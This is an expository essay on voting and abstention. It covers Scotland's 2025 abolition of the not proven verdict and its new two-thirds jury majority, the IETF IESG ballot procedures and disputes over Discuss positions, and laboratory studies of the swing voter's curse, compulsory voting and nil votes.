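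Judges also could not tell jurors how to choose between not proven and not guilty, because the law did not distinguish them. Some mock jurors believed that prosecutors could retry a person after a not proven verdict but not after a not guilty verdict, a mistake that clearer instructions could have corrected. Confusion was not limited to this verdict, as only 34 of the 227 people in the 2022 experiment knew that a Scottish jury has fifteen members.

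### The 2025 Act

The Scottish Parliament approved the *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* on 17 September 2025. The vote was 71 to 46 with one abstention, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *New laws send criminal justice system into uncharted waters* (2025). Section 65 leaves juries with two verdicts, guilty and not guilty, and requires about two thirds of jurors to vote guilty for a conviction. The number depends on how many jurors remain, since a trial can continue with as few as 12 if some die or the court discharges them.

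| Jurors remaining | Votes needed for guilty |
|---|---|
| 15 | 10 |
| 14 | 10 |
| 13 | 9 |
| 12 | 8 |

If too few jurors vote guilty, the jury must return a verdict of not guilty. A jury that favours conviction by 9 to 6 must now acquit. The required majority is still calculated from the whole jury.

Sections 65 and 66 took effect on 1 January 2026. Section 66 removes not proven from trials without a jury. The Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) explains that the new rules apply to jury trials in which the jury had not yet heard the indictment by that date, and to other trials in which the first witness had not yet taken the oath.

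### Why the threshold moved as well

In its 2021 public consultation, *The not proven verdict and related reforms*, the Scottish Government asked whether abolishing the verdict would require changes to jury size or to the majority needed for conviction. The bill of April 2023 proposed juries of 12, with eight votes needed to convict, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Justice reforms published in new Holyrood bill* (2023). Parliament kept juries of 15 but retained the bill's two-thirds requirement.

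According to the Scottish Government's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Bill*, a factsheet on the earlier version, the higher majority is meant to keep convictions safe, because jurors may be more likely to convict when they have only two verdicts. This problem had appeared in the mock juries, where 30% of jurors favoured guilty after deliberating under the Scottish system of the time, compared with 37% when the only difference was the lack of a not proven verdict. The 37% was the highest share for any combination of jury size, majority and number of verdicts.

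A rough calculation shows how the two changes might offset each other. Suppose each of fifteen jurors favours guilty with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and the jury's verdict follows these initial views. The second assumption is fairly realistic for majority voting, because initial views predicted the verdicts of 30 of the 32 simple-majority mock juries. Under these assumptions, the probability of a conviction is the probability that at least eight, or at least ten, of the fifteen jurors favour guilty, depending on the majority required.

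| *p* with three verdicts, then with two | Three verdicts, eight votes | Two verdicts, eight votes | Two verdicts, ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28%, then 38% (as in the mock trials) | 3% | 17% | 2% |
| 60%, then 70% (a stronger case) | 79% | 95% | 72% |
| 60% in both (the option draws no guilty votes) | 79% | 79% | 40% |

In the first two rows, abolition alone makes conviction much more likely, and the higher threshold then lowers the probability to slightly below its original level. In the third row, abolition does not raise the probability, so the higher threshold makes conviction harder. Which row is most realistic matters especially for rape trials, where the mock-jury study found that the third verdict had no significant effect. Rape Crisis Scotland, which supports survivors of sexual violence, feared that the new majority would make convictions harder to obtain in these cases.

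The calculation leaves out deliberation, which might bring a divided jury to ten votes. Chalmers and colleagues expect the new majority to have a limited effect, since juries elsewhere rarely fail to agree even when they must be unanimous. But those juries have to agree to reach any verdict, which gives them a reason to keep talking. In Scotland, six jurors can secure an acquittal by holding out for it. This comparison may therefore understate how much the threshold matters.

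The Law Society had the opposite worry, that the reform would lead to wrongful convictions. A jury of fifteen can still convict when five jurors disagree, whereas most comparable systems require unanimity or close to it. The Morning Star (2025) reported that Justice Secretary Angela Constance said the aim was to modernise the system, not to increase convictions. A threshold chosen to offset the loss of the not proven verdict fits that aim, but nobody had tested two verdicts combined with a ten-vote threshold.

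### Evidence since January 2026

The practical effects had not yet been fully assessed in June 2026, according to the WS Society's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2026), an analysis by a Scottish lawyers' association. No official body appears to have published conviction figures for the new system yet. Such figures will be hard to interpret because both changes began on the same day and should push convictions in opposite directions. A stable conviction rate could mean that neither change had much effect or that they cancelled each other out.

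The Act also makes it possible to study real juries. Since 1 January 2026, Scotland's most senior judge has been able to let researchers ask jurors what they said and how they voted. Vote counts would show how often juries now acquit with eight or nine votes for guilty, enough to convict under the old threshold. To learn how a third verdict affects voting, researchers would still need mock juries or the memories of people who served before the change.

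## The Internet standards ballot: asking for discussion or delay

Unlike a Scottish juror with doubts, who could only acquit, the people who approve internet standards can hold a document until its authors have dealt with the doubts. Volunteers in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) write these standards in working groups, often over several years. After a public comment period called Last Call, the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) decides whether to publish the document.

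The committee had 14 members, called Area Directors, in 2026, according to the IETF's *Internet Engineering Steering Group (iesg)*. Each oversees a field such as routing or security. *Handling Ballot Positions* (IESG, 2022) explains that every two weeks they review about 7 to 14 documents, or 200 to 400 pages, and then hold a conference call. Most directors have never seen a given document before this review.

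### What each position means

The IESG (2025) defines the positions in *IESG Ballot Procedures for Documents*.

| Position | Meaning | Effect on a proposed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The director has read the document and supports it | counts as support |
| No Objection | The director does not object to its going forward | counts as support |
| Discuss | The director wants a change or a conversation first | blocks approval |
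| Abstain | The director cannot support the document | stays in the base without adding support |
| Recuse | The director has a conflict of interest | leaves the base |
| Defer | The director wants one more cycle to read it | postpones the decision |

A standard passes if at least one director votes Yes, at least two thirds of the directors who have not recused themselves choose Yes or No Objection, and nobody holds a Discuss. If two thirds is not a whole number, the IESG rounds it up. An informational, experimental or historic document needs one Yes and no Discuss, so abstentions don't affect it.

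Two of the names, No Objection and Abstain, are misleading. A director may choose No Objection to mean "This is outside my area of expertise", trusting colleagues who know the subject, so an unsure answer counts as support. Abstain expresses opposition. A director may choose it because the document seems too flawed to be worth discussing, or because they don't want to block the others. Brian Carpenter (2011), in *IESG voting procedures*, remarked that one could call it "abstain" or "no", because it means the director has objections that nobody can fix.

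A director who chooses Defer postpones the decision by one cycle. A second postponement requires "very unusual circumstances" and the consent of the IESG's chair. The decision waits until the agreed time runs out or every director who asked for the delay takes a position, whichever comes first. An IETF wiki page for new directors is stricter, allowing a deferral "once only", and adds that most directors feel bad if they have to ask for one.

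### A no with a condition attached

A Discuss can mean "I think we need to talk about this", but more often it is a conditional no, meaning the director would support the document, or at least stop blocking it, if the authors made certain changes. The director must post an explanation with the Discuss and should email it to everyone affected. According to another IETF wiki page, directors should make their reasons clear and actionable, and preferably suggest a fix.

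This duty exists because authors can't meet a condition they don't know. Authors are free to ignore an ordinary comment, but a Discuss can block their document, so they must answer it, even if only to convince the area director (AD) that nothing is wrong. The IESG admits to authors that "Sometimes ADs are just wrong".

The IESG also limits the reasons a director may give for a Discuss. The current statement of its criteria dates from 2014, according to the IESG's list of active statements. *DISCUSS Criteria* (Nottingham, 2023) reproduces the criteria and proposes putting them under the control of the wider IETF. A Discuss is legitimate if, for example, nobody could implement the specification as written, two independent implementations would probably fail to work together, or widespread use would create serious security holes. It can also concern procedure, such as substantive Last Call comments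 that the document doesn't address.

A director should not use a Discuss to express a preference between two technically sound designs, to correct style, or to repeat an objection that the working group has properly considered. A director also may not paste in an outside review without being able to defend it.

The criteria also rule out an "IOU" Discuss, where a director suspects a problem but promises to explain it later. That director should choose Defer, or No Objection if the IESG has already deferred the document once. So if a director still can't explain the doubt after the extra time, the ballot counts as support.

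If a document's flaws can't be fixed, the director should normally abstain. But if the document might do significant damage to the internet or is badly incompatible with its architecture, the director may hold a Discuss that no revision would satisfy. Under the criteria, this should be extremely rare.

### A ballot of fifteen

Suppose the IESG has 15 directors, as it did in 2013. On a proposed standard, 3 vote Yes, 8 No Objection, 2 Abstain, 1 Recuse and 1 Discuss. The document needs support from two thirds of the 14 directors who have not recused themselves, which rounds up to 10. It has 11, counting the Yes and No Objection votes, so only the Discuss is holding it up.

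| What happens next | Directors in support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The authors fix the flaw, and the director moves to No Objection | 12 | passes |
| The director gives up and moves to Abstain | 11 | passes |
| The director keeps the Discuss, but nobody supports it at a second call | 11 | passes by override |
| The director keeps the Discuss, and a colleague supports it | 11 | still blocked |

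The third row is the *single Discuss procedure*. The director who sponsors the document puts it on the agenda again, and the IESG approves it over the lone objection. One colleague can prevent this by writing a comment in support of the Discuss, even while keeping a position of No Objection.

If the case in the fourth row leads to deadlock, the chair can call for the *alternate procedure*. Every director must then read the document by a set date and vote Yes, No or Recuse, with Discuss and Abstain no longer available. The document is approved if at least two thirds of the directors who have not recused themselves vote Yes (again 10 of 14) and no more than two vote No.

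The objecting director and the colleague presumably vote No. If both former abstainers and everyone else vote Yes, the document passes 12 to 2. If one former abstainer votes No instead, it fails 11 to 3, because a document can have at most two No votes, even if more than two thirds vote Yes. When all 14 directors vote, that limit makes the two-thirds requirement redundant, since it already guarantees at least 12 Yes votes. Any three directors can therefore reject a document, whereas four could abstain on the normal ballot without stopping it. A rejected document goes back to the working group, which may drop part of it or resubmit it as an experiment.

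These procedures matter more as a threat than in use. An IETF wiki page lists only one case since 2015 in which the IESG departed from the normal procedure, when it overrode a single Discuss in November 2017. In other disputes, the sides reach agreement, the objector abstains, or the document remains stalled.

### Abstain, Recuse and the number needed

An abstaining director still counts in the base, so abstaining makes two thirds harder to reach, as in the Bundesrat. A director who recuses isn't counted, but because of rounding this doesn't always lower the number of supporters needed.

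| Recused, of fifteen | Base | Support needed | Abstentions that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 5 |

The first recusal hurts the document as much as an abstention would, because it removes a possible supporter but leaves the requirement at ten. The second and third recusals each lower the requirement by one. A director who posts no position on a standard also stays in the base, so the IESG's secretary asks for missing positions during the call. ICANN's council, by contrast, keeps its base fixed even when a councillor has a conflict of interest.

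### How long a Discuss lasts

Discusses are common. In a 2005 email that Carpenter (2015) later made public in *DISCUSS percentage question*, Bill Fenner counted the standards and best-practice documents that the IESG had approved over the previous year. Of those 211 documents, 149 (71%) had drawn at least one Discuss. Many documents are therefore approved after drawing a Discuss, but the count excludes those that drew one and were never approved.

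The IETF's *IESG discuss positions* lists every Discuss currently open. A copy from 2026 shows 46 of them on 20 draft documents. They had been open for a median of 34 days, and the two oldest for 135 days. Their final durations will be longer, since all were still open. But the list also overrepresents slow cases, because a Discuss that a director clears within two days is unlikely to appear on it.

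Fifteen of the 20 drafts had at least two Discusses against them, so the single Discuss procedure could not have helped any of them as they stood. Twelve of the 20 drafts were waiting for the authors to submit a revision, and the other eight were waiting for a director to follow up.

When he was a director, Arkko (2008) also found in *Measuring IETF and IESG trends* that authors account for much of the waiting. By his rough figures, half the time between a working group's request for publication and the IESG's approval was spent waiting for authors, a quarter waiting for directors and a quarter in compulsory waits such as Last Call. Documents that needed no revision were very rare, and went through about five times as fast. He warned that the underlying records were unreliable.

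Nobody seems to have counted how often a Discuss changes a text, but Arkko's IETF blog post *Balancing the Process* (2013) says that authors revise at least 90% of documents during Last Call and IESG review. Many of the changes are editorial. Arkko thought the vast majority of the changes were necessary, but he had helped to run the process he was judging.

The whole review takes up a small part of the time needed to produce a standard. Huitema (2021), in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, traced 20 randomly chosen documents, 17 of which had gone through the IETF's process. On average, those 17 took 1,200 days from first draft to publication, including 110 days from Last Call to IESG approval. The current version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, spent 34 of its 1,576 days at that stage.

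Some delays were much longer than average. A short document advising against two obsolete encryption methods spent 313 days in review. Huitema attributes this mostly to an unresolved IESG discussion about the status of an older document, which nobody pushed forward for a while.

The average time from a standard's first draft to its publication also rose, from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020, according to *Speed of the standards process* (2023), a message to an IETF mailing list. IESG review can account for only a small part of that increase. It takes about 110 days, so even if it had taken no time in 2001, it would explain less than a sixth of the 701 extra days.

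### Complaints of misuse

The best-documented complaint concerns a revision of the standard for sending email. After Last Call, a director held a Discuss because the document's examples used domain names not reserved for that purpose. Klensin (2008) appealed on 13 June in *Appeal against IESG blocking DISCUSS on draft-klensin-rfc2821bis*. In a follow-up under the same title, he wrote that the main issue was an abuse of process and authority, rather than the names. He argued that the community had clearly opposed the IESG imposing new requirements on a document after Last Call.

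The IESG answered on 7 July in its *Response to appeal from John Klensin dated 13-Jun-2008* (2008). It had agreed that the domain names in some examples "should not prevent publication", even though it found that the practice could cause harm. Klensin got the block removed, but only through a public appeal. In the response, quoted in *More new text for 2821bis*, the IESG said the public arguments over the appeal had helped the directors to agree. Its chair also promised, in the same email thread, to look for ways to reduce late surprises.

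Directors and authors also disagree about what the criteria allow. In *Magnus Westerlund's Discuss on draft-ietf-iasa2-rfc7776bis-02* (2019), one participant argued that readability could not justify a Discuss, and another asked where in the criteria that rule appeared. The criteria exclude matters of style but allow a Discuss when a specification is too unclear to implement, and a badly organised document can fall between the two.

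A director may clear a Discuss and still have reservations. In *Ballot positions on draft-ietf-iasa2-rfc7437bis*, participants had objected that a working group should not have to take on extra work before finishing its task. A director then moved from Discuss to No Objection, but wrote that he was "still quite uncomfortable" with the document. His position counts the same as a colleague's confident approval.

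### Voting on delay first

One IESG director can hold a document without winning a vote, whereas an assembly that follows Robert's Rules can postpone a motion only if a majority votes to do so before the main vote.

Suppose 100 members are considering a proposal. Forty want to adopt it now, 35 want to reject it and 25 want to delay the decision. If all three options are on one ballot and the one with the most votes wins, the assembly adopts the proposal. If an option needs a majority of all members, none has the required 51 votes and the default outcome applies. If the assembly treats the 25 as abstainers and compares only yes with no, the proposal passes by 40 to 35.

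If the assembly votes on delay first, the result depends on what the other 75 do:

| Vote on delay | For and against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 want to decide now | 25 to 75 | delay fails, and the main vote follows |
| The 35 opponents vote for delay | 60 to 40 | delay |
| The 40 supporters vote for delay | 65 to 35 | delay |

In the first row, the 25 who wanted a delay decide the main vote. If all 25 abstain, the proposal passes by 40 to 35. If they all vote, at least 11 must vote yes for it to pass. If they all vote no because they consider the proposal premature, it fails by 40 to 60. The original split doesn't show whether they would abstain or how they would vote.

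For delay to win, at least 26 of the other 75 must prefer waiting to the decision they expect. This is plausible if delay is everyone else's second choice. Opponents who expect the proposal to pass would then vote for delay to stop it, and supporters who expect it to fail would do so to save it. If the 75 agree on how the main vote would go, the side that expects to lose has a reason to join the 25.

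The reasoning fails if both sides expect to win, because then all 75 vote against delay. It also fails if the side that expects to lose would rather lose now than wait. Supporters may feel that way if the proposal's funding is about to run out, and opponents may prefer a quick defeat to months of uncertainty.

Under the IESG's rule, if a body of 100 voted 40 Yes, 35 Abstain and 25 Discuss, the 25 would block the document whatever the other 75 wanted. If the authors then satisfied those 25 members, and all of them moved to No Objection, the document would have 65 Yes and No Objection votes, two short of the 67 it needs.

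## Laboratory elections: when uninformed voters do better to abstain

An IESG director who doesn't know a document's subject can choose No Objection and rely on colleagues who do. In an ordinary election, the nearest equivalent is to abstain.

Suppose three people must choose between two answers, and all of them want the right one. One is an expert who picks it with probability 0.9. The other two pick it with probability 0.6 each. Their errors are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more or less likely. A majority is right in three cases:

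- All three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324.
- The expert and exactly one of the others are right: 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432.
- The expert is wrong and both of the others are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

These add up to 0.792, so the group is right 79.2% of the time. If the two weaker voters abstain, the expert decides alone and is right 90% of the time. The table gives the other possibilities, assuming a coin toss settles ties.

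| Who votes | Group is right |
|---|---|
| All three | 79.2% |
| The expert and one weaker voter | 75% |
| The expert alone | 90% |
| The two weaker voters | 60% |
| Nobody | 50% |

No way of combining the three opinions is right more than 90% of the time, because even when both weaker voters disagree with the expert, she is four times as likely to be right as they are (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, against 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036).

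The weaker voters still need to coordinate. If one votes, the other should vote too, because 79.2% is better than 75%, and if one abstains, the other should also abstain. Each outcome is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no voter can do better by changing only her own choice.

The figures also assume that the voters make mistakes independently. If the two weaker voters always made the same mistakes, they would outvote the expert whenever they disagreed with her, and the group would be right only 60% of the time. The same problem can arise when several AI models vote.

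### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for having everyone vote is the *Condorcet jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If an odd number of voters each pick the right answer independently, with the same probability above one half, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, about 75% with eleven and about 98% with 101. It takes about 40 such voters to match one expert who is right 90% of the time.

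The theorem doesn't contradict the example, because it assumes equally good voters. It also takes their information as given. Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2017), in *Voting with endogenous information acquisition*, point out that a larger group is unambiguously better when information is free. If voters have to pay for it, each has a reason to leave the expense to the others.

### The swing voter's curse

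In the Illinois elections of 1994, 3,106,566 people voted for governor but only 2,144,200 voted on an amendment to the state constitution. The amendment came first on the ballot, so fatigue can't explain the difference. The effort of getting to the polls can't easily explain it either, since the people who skipped the amendment were already there.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, proposed that uninformed voters abstain because others know more. In their model, the world is in one of two states, and each of two candidates is the better choice in one of them. *Independents* want the candidate who suits the true state, while *partisans* prefer the same candidate in both. Informed voters know the state, and the rest know only how likely each state is. Nobody knows exactly how many voters of each kind there are. Voting is free, the candidate with more votes wins,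 and a coin toss settles a tie.

A ballot changes the outcome only if the voter is pivotal, so she should ask what would have to be true for her to be pivotal. Suppose the choice is between the status quo and a reform of unknown cost. Everyone would want the reform if the cost were low and the status quo if it were high. The uninformed voters think there is a 90% chance that the cost is high, and they know that at least one voter is informed.

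If all the uninformed voters follow this belief and choose the status quo, one of them can be pivotal only if informed voters have chosen the reform, which they would do only if the cost is low. So she should vote for the reform, because it is the better choice when her ballot matters. But if all the uninformed voters switch to the reform, any one of them would do better to switch back.

Uninformed voters can avoid this problem by abstaining. If the other uninformed voters abstain, one more can change the result only if there is exactly one informed voter and she votes against that person. Her vote would then turn a correct decision into a coin toss, so she does better to abstain, even though she is 90% sure that the status quo is right.

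The term "swing voter's curse" comes from the *winner's curse* in auctions. The company that wins an oil lease has usually overestimated its value, since every rival valued it lower. A sensible bidder allows for this before bidding, just as a sensible voter considers what she could infer if her vote were decisive.

The argument can be made general. Call the candidates X and Y, and compare a vote for each with abstaining. When the other votes are tied, a vote for X gains exactly what a vote for Y loses, so these cases cancel when the two gains are added together. That leaves the cases where one candidate is a single vote behind. A vote for that candidate turns a defeat into a coin toss, which helps if the candidate is the right one and hurts otherwise. So:

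gain from voting X + gain from voting Y = ½ × (chance that the right candidate is one vote behind − chance that the wrong candidate is one vote behind).

Suppose that partisans are evenly balanced and the other uninformed voters abstain. All the informed independents vote for the right candidate, so the wrong candidate is more likely than the right one to be one vote behind. As a result, an uninformed voter's expected gains from voting for X and from voting for Y have a negative sum. If she is indifferent between X and Y, the two gains are equal, so both are negative and she should abstain.

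Feddersen and Pesendorfer's proof relies on the same comparison even when partisans are unbalanced. The comparison can fail in that case, because a large partisan lead can leave the right candidate behind more often than the wrong one. Fey and Kim (2000) address an error in the paper in a comment also titled *The Swing Voter's Curse*, and they credit Bahar Leventoglu with discovering it.

### Voting against a partisan lead

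If one candidate has more partisans, some uninformed independents should vote for the other. In an example with roughly the proportions that Feddersen and Pesendorfer use, 36 of 100 voters always support X, 28 always support Y and 36 are independents. About 4 of the independents are informed and 32 are not.

If all 32 uninformed voters abstained, X would be expected to win by 36 to 32 even when Y was right. A close result would then suggest that informed voters were supporting Y, so an uninformed voter should vote for Y, even if she thought beforehand that X was probably better. But if all 32 voted for Y, Y would be expected to win whichever candidate was right, and a close result would suggest that X was right.

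The incentive to switch between voting for Y and abstaining disappears only when the uninformed voters exactly offset the partisan lead. Eight of the 32 vote for Y, which ties the count at 36 to 36, and the other 24 abstain. The four informed voters then decide the election by 40 to 36. In the model, the uninformed independents can't coordinate on which eight should vote, so each votes for Y with probability 8/32, or one quarter.

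If there are too few uninformed independents to offset one candidate's lead among partisans, they should all vote for the other candidate. Whenever independents outnumber that lead, a large electorate that follows these strategies almost always elects the candidate it would have chosen with full information.

### Groups of seven

Information and turnout go together in real elections. In a Copenhagen referendum, residents of four of the city's fifteen districts received detailed information about the choices, and people with more information were more likely to vote. This doesn't establish the swing voter's curse, because a simpler theory, in which people vote when they feel confident, predicts the same thing.

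Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, designed an experiment for which the two theories predict different results. They ran four sessions with 14 Princeton students each. Computers divided the students into new groups of seven for each of 30 rounds, which made 240 elections in total.

Each group had to identify a jar as red or yellow. The red jar held six white balls and two red ones, and the yellow jar held six white and two yellow. Each student privately drew one ball, with a one in four chance of getting a coloured one, which revealed the jar. A white ball gave no information. The students then voted for red, voted for yellow or abstained. Everyone in the group, including those who had abstained, earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong.

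The researchers varied the chance of the red jar (1/2 or 5/9) and the number of votes (zero, two or four) that a computer cast for red in every election, whatever the truth. These votes represented partisans.

Even when red is slightly more likely and there are no computer votes, a student with a white ball should abstain. Suppose the other six abstain unless they are informed. If none of them is informed, which has a probability of 0.178, a vote for red replaces a coin toss with a guess that is right 5/9 of the time. This raises the group's overall chance of success by about one percentage point. But if exactly one of the six is informed and the jar is yellow, which has a probability of 0.158, a vote for red turns certain success into a coin toss. This lowers the group's overall chance of success by about eight points.

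With two computer votes for red, abstaining is no longer best for an uninformed student. If the other six vote only when informed, a vote for yellow can't do harm, because nobody else votes yellow when the jar is red and red wins anyway. When the jar is yellow, the extra vote can help yellow win if only one or two of the others are informed. However, if every uninformed student voted yellow, yellow would usually win even when the jar was red. In equilibrium, each uninformed student votes yellow about a third of the time.

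| Chance of red jar | Computer votes for red | Abstention, predicted | Abstention, observed | Yellow votes, predicted | Yellow votes, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 100% | 91% | 0% | 8% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 64% | 51% | 36% | 43% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 24% | 19% | 76% | 77% |
| 5/9 | 0 | 100% | 73% | 0% | 7% |
| 5/9 | 2 | 67% | 63% | 33% | 30% |
| 5/9 | 4 | 27% | 38% | 73% | 58% |

The percentages are for students who drew a white ball. All 422 times a student drew a coloured ball, the student voted for the correct jar.

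The confidence theory explains these results poorly. Students who simply voted for the more likely jar would choose red whenever its chance was 5/9, regardless of how many votes the computer cast. About 20% did so when there were no computer votes, but only 6% did with two and 4% with four. Most of the others moved towards yellow, although they had no evidence for it and red was more likely.

The students did not match the equilibrium exactly, and their groups were right less often as a result. In equilibrium, a group with no computer votes and exactly one informed member would always have been right. Such groups were right 87.5% of the time when the jars were equally likely and 75% when red was more likely. Groups with three or more informed members were almost certain to be right, even against four computer votes.

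The groups would have done much worse if the uninformed had voted at random. With equally likely jars and no computer votes, a group whose uninformed members all abstain is wrong only if nobody is informed and the coin toss picks the wrong jar, so it is right 93% of the time. If the uninformed members all guess, each voter is right with probability 0.625 and the majority of seven is right 76% of the time.

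The published version, *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009), concludes that voters "act as if they are aware of the swing voter's curse". The experiment recorded their choices but not their reasoning, so it does not show whether they understood the curse. Votes for red became less common over the rounds, so some students may have learned from the results rather than working out the best choice in advance.

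### Larger groups

In *Information and Pivotal Voter Models in Large Laboratory Elections*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2007) repeated the experiment at New York University with 17 or 21 students per group and zero, six or twelve partisan votes. Without partisans, 83% to 88% of uninformed students abstained, and their groups chose correctly at least 98% of the time.

With twelve partisan votes, the groups were right only 39% of the time when the jars were equally likely and 69% when red was likelier. The predicted figures were above 90%. Too few uninformed students voted against the partisans, and up to a fifth voted with them.

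This made a large difference in the session with 21 students and equally likely jars, where on average about 16 students were uninformed and 5 informed. When the jar was yellow, yellow could expect 12 or 13 votes at the observed rates, including those of the informed students, and red about 15. At the predicted rates, yellow would have won by about 16 to 12. The moderate gap between predicted and observed individual behaviour was enough to change the expected winner.

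### Letting the experts decide

In these experiments, informed voters were always right, and nobody knew how many there were. In a committee, by contrast, members often know who the expert is, and the expert can be wrong. Morton and Tyran (2008) studied this case in *Let the Experts Decide?* with 141 people in Copenhagen. Participants stayed in fixed groups of three, but their roles changed from round to round, and everyone was told how accurate each member's information was. Each member gained 30 points if the majority was correct and lost 70 if it was wrong.

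| Accuracy of the three members | Group right if all vote | Group right if weaker members abstain | Weaker members who abstained | Groups' observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.65, 0.65 | 83% | 90% | 92% | 87% |
| 0.83, 0.79, 0.79 | 90% | 83% | 42% | 84% |
| 0.83, 0.83, 0.79 | 91% | 83% | 32% | 86% |

The first row resembles the opening example, and nearly all the weaker members abstained. In the second row they should have voted. Two members with accuracy *q* who agree with each other are right with probability

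q² / (q² + (1 − q)²).

When the pair agree, they are right 78% of the time if *q* = 0.65. That is less than the expert's 90%, so the group does better if they can't outvote her. If *q* = 0.79, they are right 93% of the time, compared with 83% for the expert, and the group benefits when they overrule her. The pair in the opening example are right 69% of the time when they agree.

Yet the weaker members in the second row abstained 42% of the time. Only the expert voting is also an equilibrium there, though a worse one than everyone voting. The expert voted alone in 30% of these elections, and all three members voted in line with their information in 41%. In another 22%, one weaker member voted and the other abstained, which is the least accurate of the three combinations, at 81%.

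These choices could reflect caution about what the other weaker member would do. Such caution can't explain the third row, where there is only one weaker member and the two experts nearly always voted. The weaker member's vote matters only when the experts disagree, and it then replaces a coin toss with a judgement that is right 79% of the time, so abstaining can only hurt. Still, weaker members abstained in about a third of cases.

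Morton and Tyran conclude that many people follow a norm of letting the experts decide, whether or not it helps. The choices of the 72 people who faced both of the first two situations support this conclusion. Half mostly abstained as the less informed member in the first and mostly voted in the second, as the better equilibria require, but another 47% mostly abstained in both. When all three members had equally good information, only 6% or 7% abstained, so people weren't simply reluctant to vote.

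Abstention also depended on previous experience. Weaker members facing a 0.90 expert abstained 83% of the time if they had first voted in groups of equals, compared with 93% to 97% if they had started in groups with an expert. People who calculated each situation afresh would have had no reason to differ. But the drop in abstention from 92% to 42% is hard to explain by habit alone. The evidence fits a mixture of people who calculate and people who defer, and perhaps some who do both.

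### When well-informed people abstain

When members with an accuracy of 0.79 abstained, the group lost good information. In the opening example, the loss would be worse if the expert abstained too, because a group whose members all left the decision to each other would be right half the time.

Under the theory, it can make sense for people other than the best-informed person to vote. *Aggregating Information by Voting* models an election in which expertise varies by degree, so every citizen has some reason to favour one side. Many still abstain in equilibrium because their peers tend to vote for the better side, which makes a mistaken vote more likely to change the result than a correct one.

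A related paper, *Information and Voting*, finds that some citizens in such an election vote no matter how many others know more. They have to weigh the risk of cancelling a better vote against the value of pooling many imperfect opinions, which Condorcet explained. Voluntary elections waste what non-voters know, but by the paper's calculation mandatory ones do worse. That calculation assumes people abstain only when it helps. Morton and Tyran's weaker members also abstained when it didn't help, and in two of the three situations their groups would have done better if everyone had been required to vote according to their information.

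### Compulsory and voluntary voting

Requiring people to vote can't make them choose the answer their own information favours. Condorcet assumed they would, but Austen-Smith and Banks questioned this in 1996. The same reasoning about pivotal voters explains why the assumption is doubtful.

Suppose the state is either red or blue, with equal probability. Each of three voters draws a ball, which is red with probability 0.9 in the red state and 0.4 in the blue state. One voter draws red, and the other two vote for the colours they drew. Her vote matters only if they drew one red and one blue ball, which makes two reds and a blue with hers. The probability of this combination is proportional to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 in the red state and to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 in the blue state. The blue state is therefore slightly more likely, and she should vote for blue despite her red ball. A blue ball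 is stronger evidence than a red one because blue balls are rare in the red state.

*Compulsory versus Voluntary Voting* (Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim, 2014) tested groups in which one colour was stronger evidence than the other. It compared compulsory voting with voluntary voting, both with and without a cost. As predicted, more people voted against their own information when voting was compulsory. When they could abstain, nearly everyone who voted followed the colour they had seen, and those with the weaker evidence abstained more often.

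People voted more often than they should have under both voluntary rules, the opposite of what Morton and Tyran found. The difference may come from how easily people could tell who knew more. In Copenhagen the experimenters labelled the expert, but here each voter had to work out that one colour was weaker evidence, without knowing what the others had drawn.

Groups were right 85% to 90% of the time under all three rules, and the differences were not statistically significant. Theory also predicts only small differences for these probabilities. The result therefore shows that people can adapt to each rule, but not that the choice of rule never matters.

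Compulsory voting might also change how much voters know. In an experiment by Großer and Seebauer, more people bought information when voting was compulsory, which gives some support to ICANN's policy of discouraging uninformed abstentions. But many people who had bought no information still voted when they were free to abstain.

### Voting as a duty

People may vote without information because they believe they ought to vote. This is a problem for a theory in which voters care only about getting the right result. In *The Case for Nil Votes*, Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro tested whether a different ballot would help. Some participants could choose a *nil vote*, an official option to support neither candidate, while others had only the two candidates. Voting was voluntary for some and compulsory for others, who faced a large penalty for abstaining. Everyone shared the goal of electing the right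 candidate, but the uninformed had no idea which one that was.

When voting was voluntary and the ballot had no nil option, 55% of uninformed participants voted for a candidate, even though voting cost them a small amount, and 45% abstained. With a nil option, 33% voted for a candidate and 21% chose nil, while the share who abstained hardly changed. The fall from 55% to 33% was statistically significant in one test but not in another.

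When voting was compulsory and the ballot had no nil option, 14% of uninformed participants handed in an invalid ballot. When the nil option was available, none did, and 39% chose it. Real elections show a similar pattern. Invalid votes make up about 20% of votes in Brazil, Peru and Ecuador, where voting is compulsory, and about 0.2% in the United Kingdom, where it is voluntary.

Duty thus explains some uninformed voting without refuting the swing voter's curse. Some people apparently wanted to take part without influencing a result they knew nothing about, and a nil vote let them do so. However, Ambrus and colleagues estimate that 45% of participants were averse to anything except a vote for a candidate, so a nil option would not have changed their behaviour. Some of them may have hoped to pick the winner, which they could do half the time by guessing.

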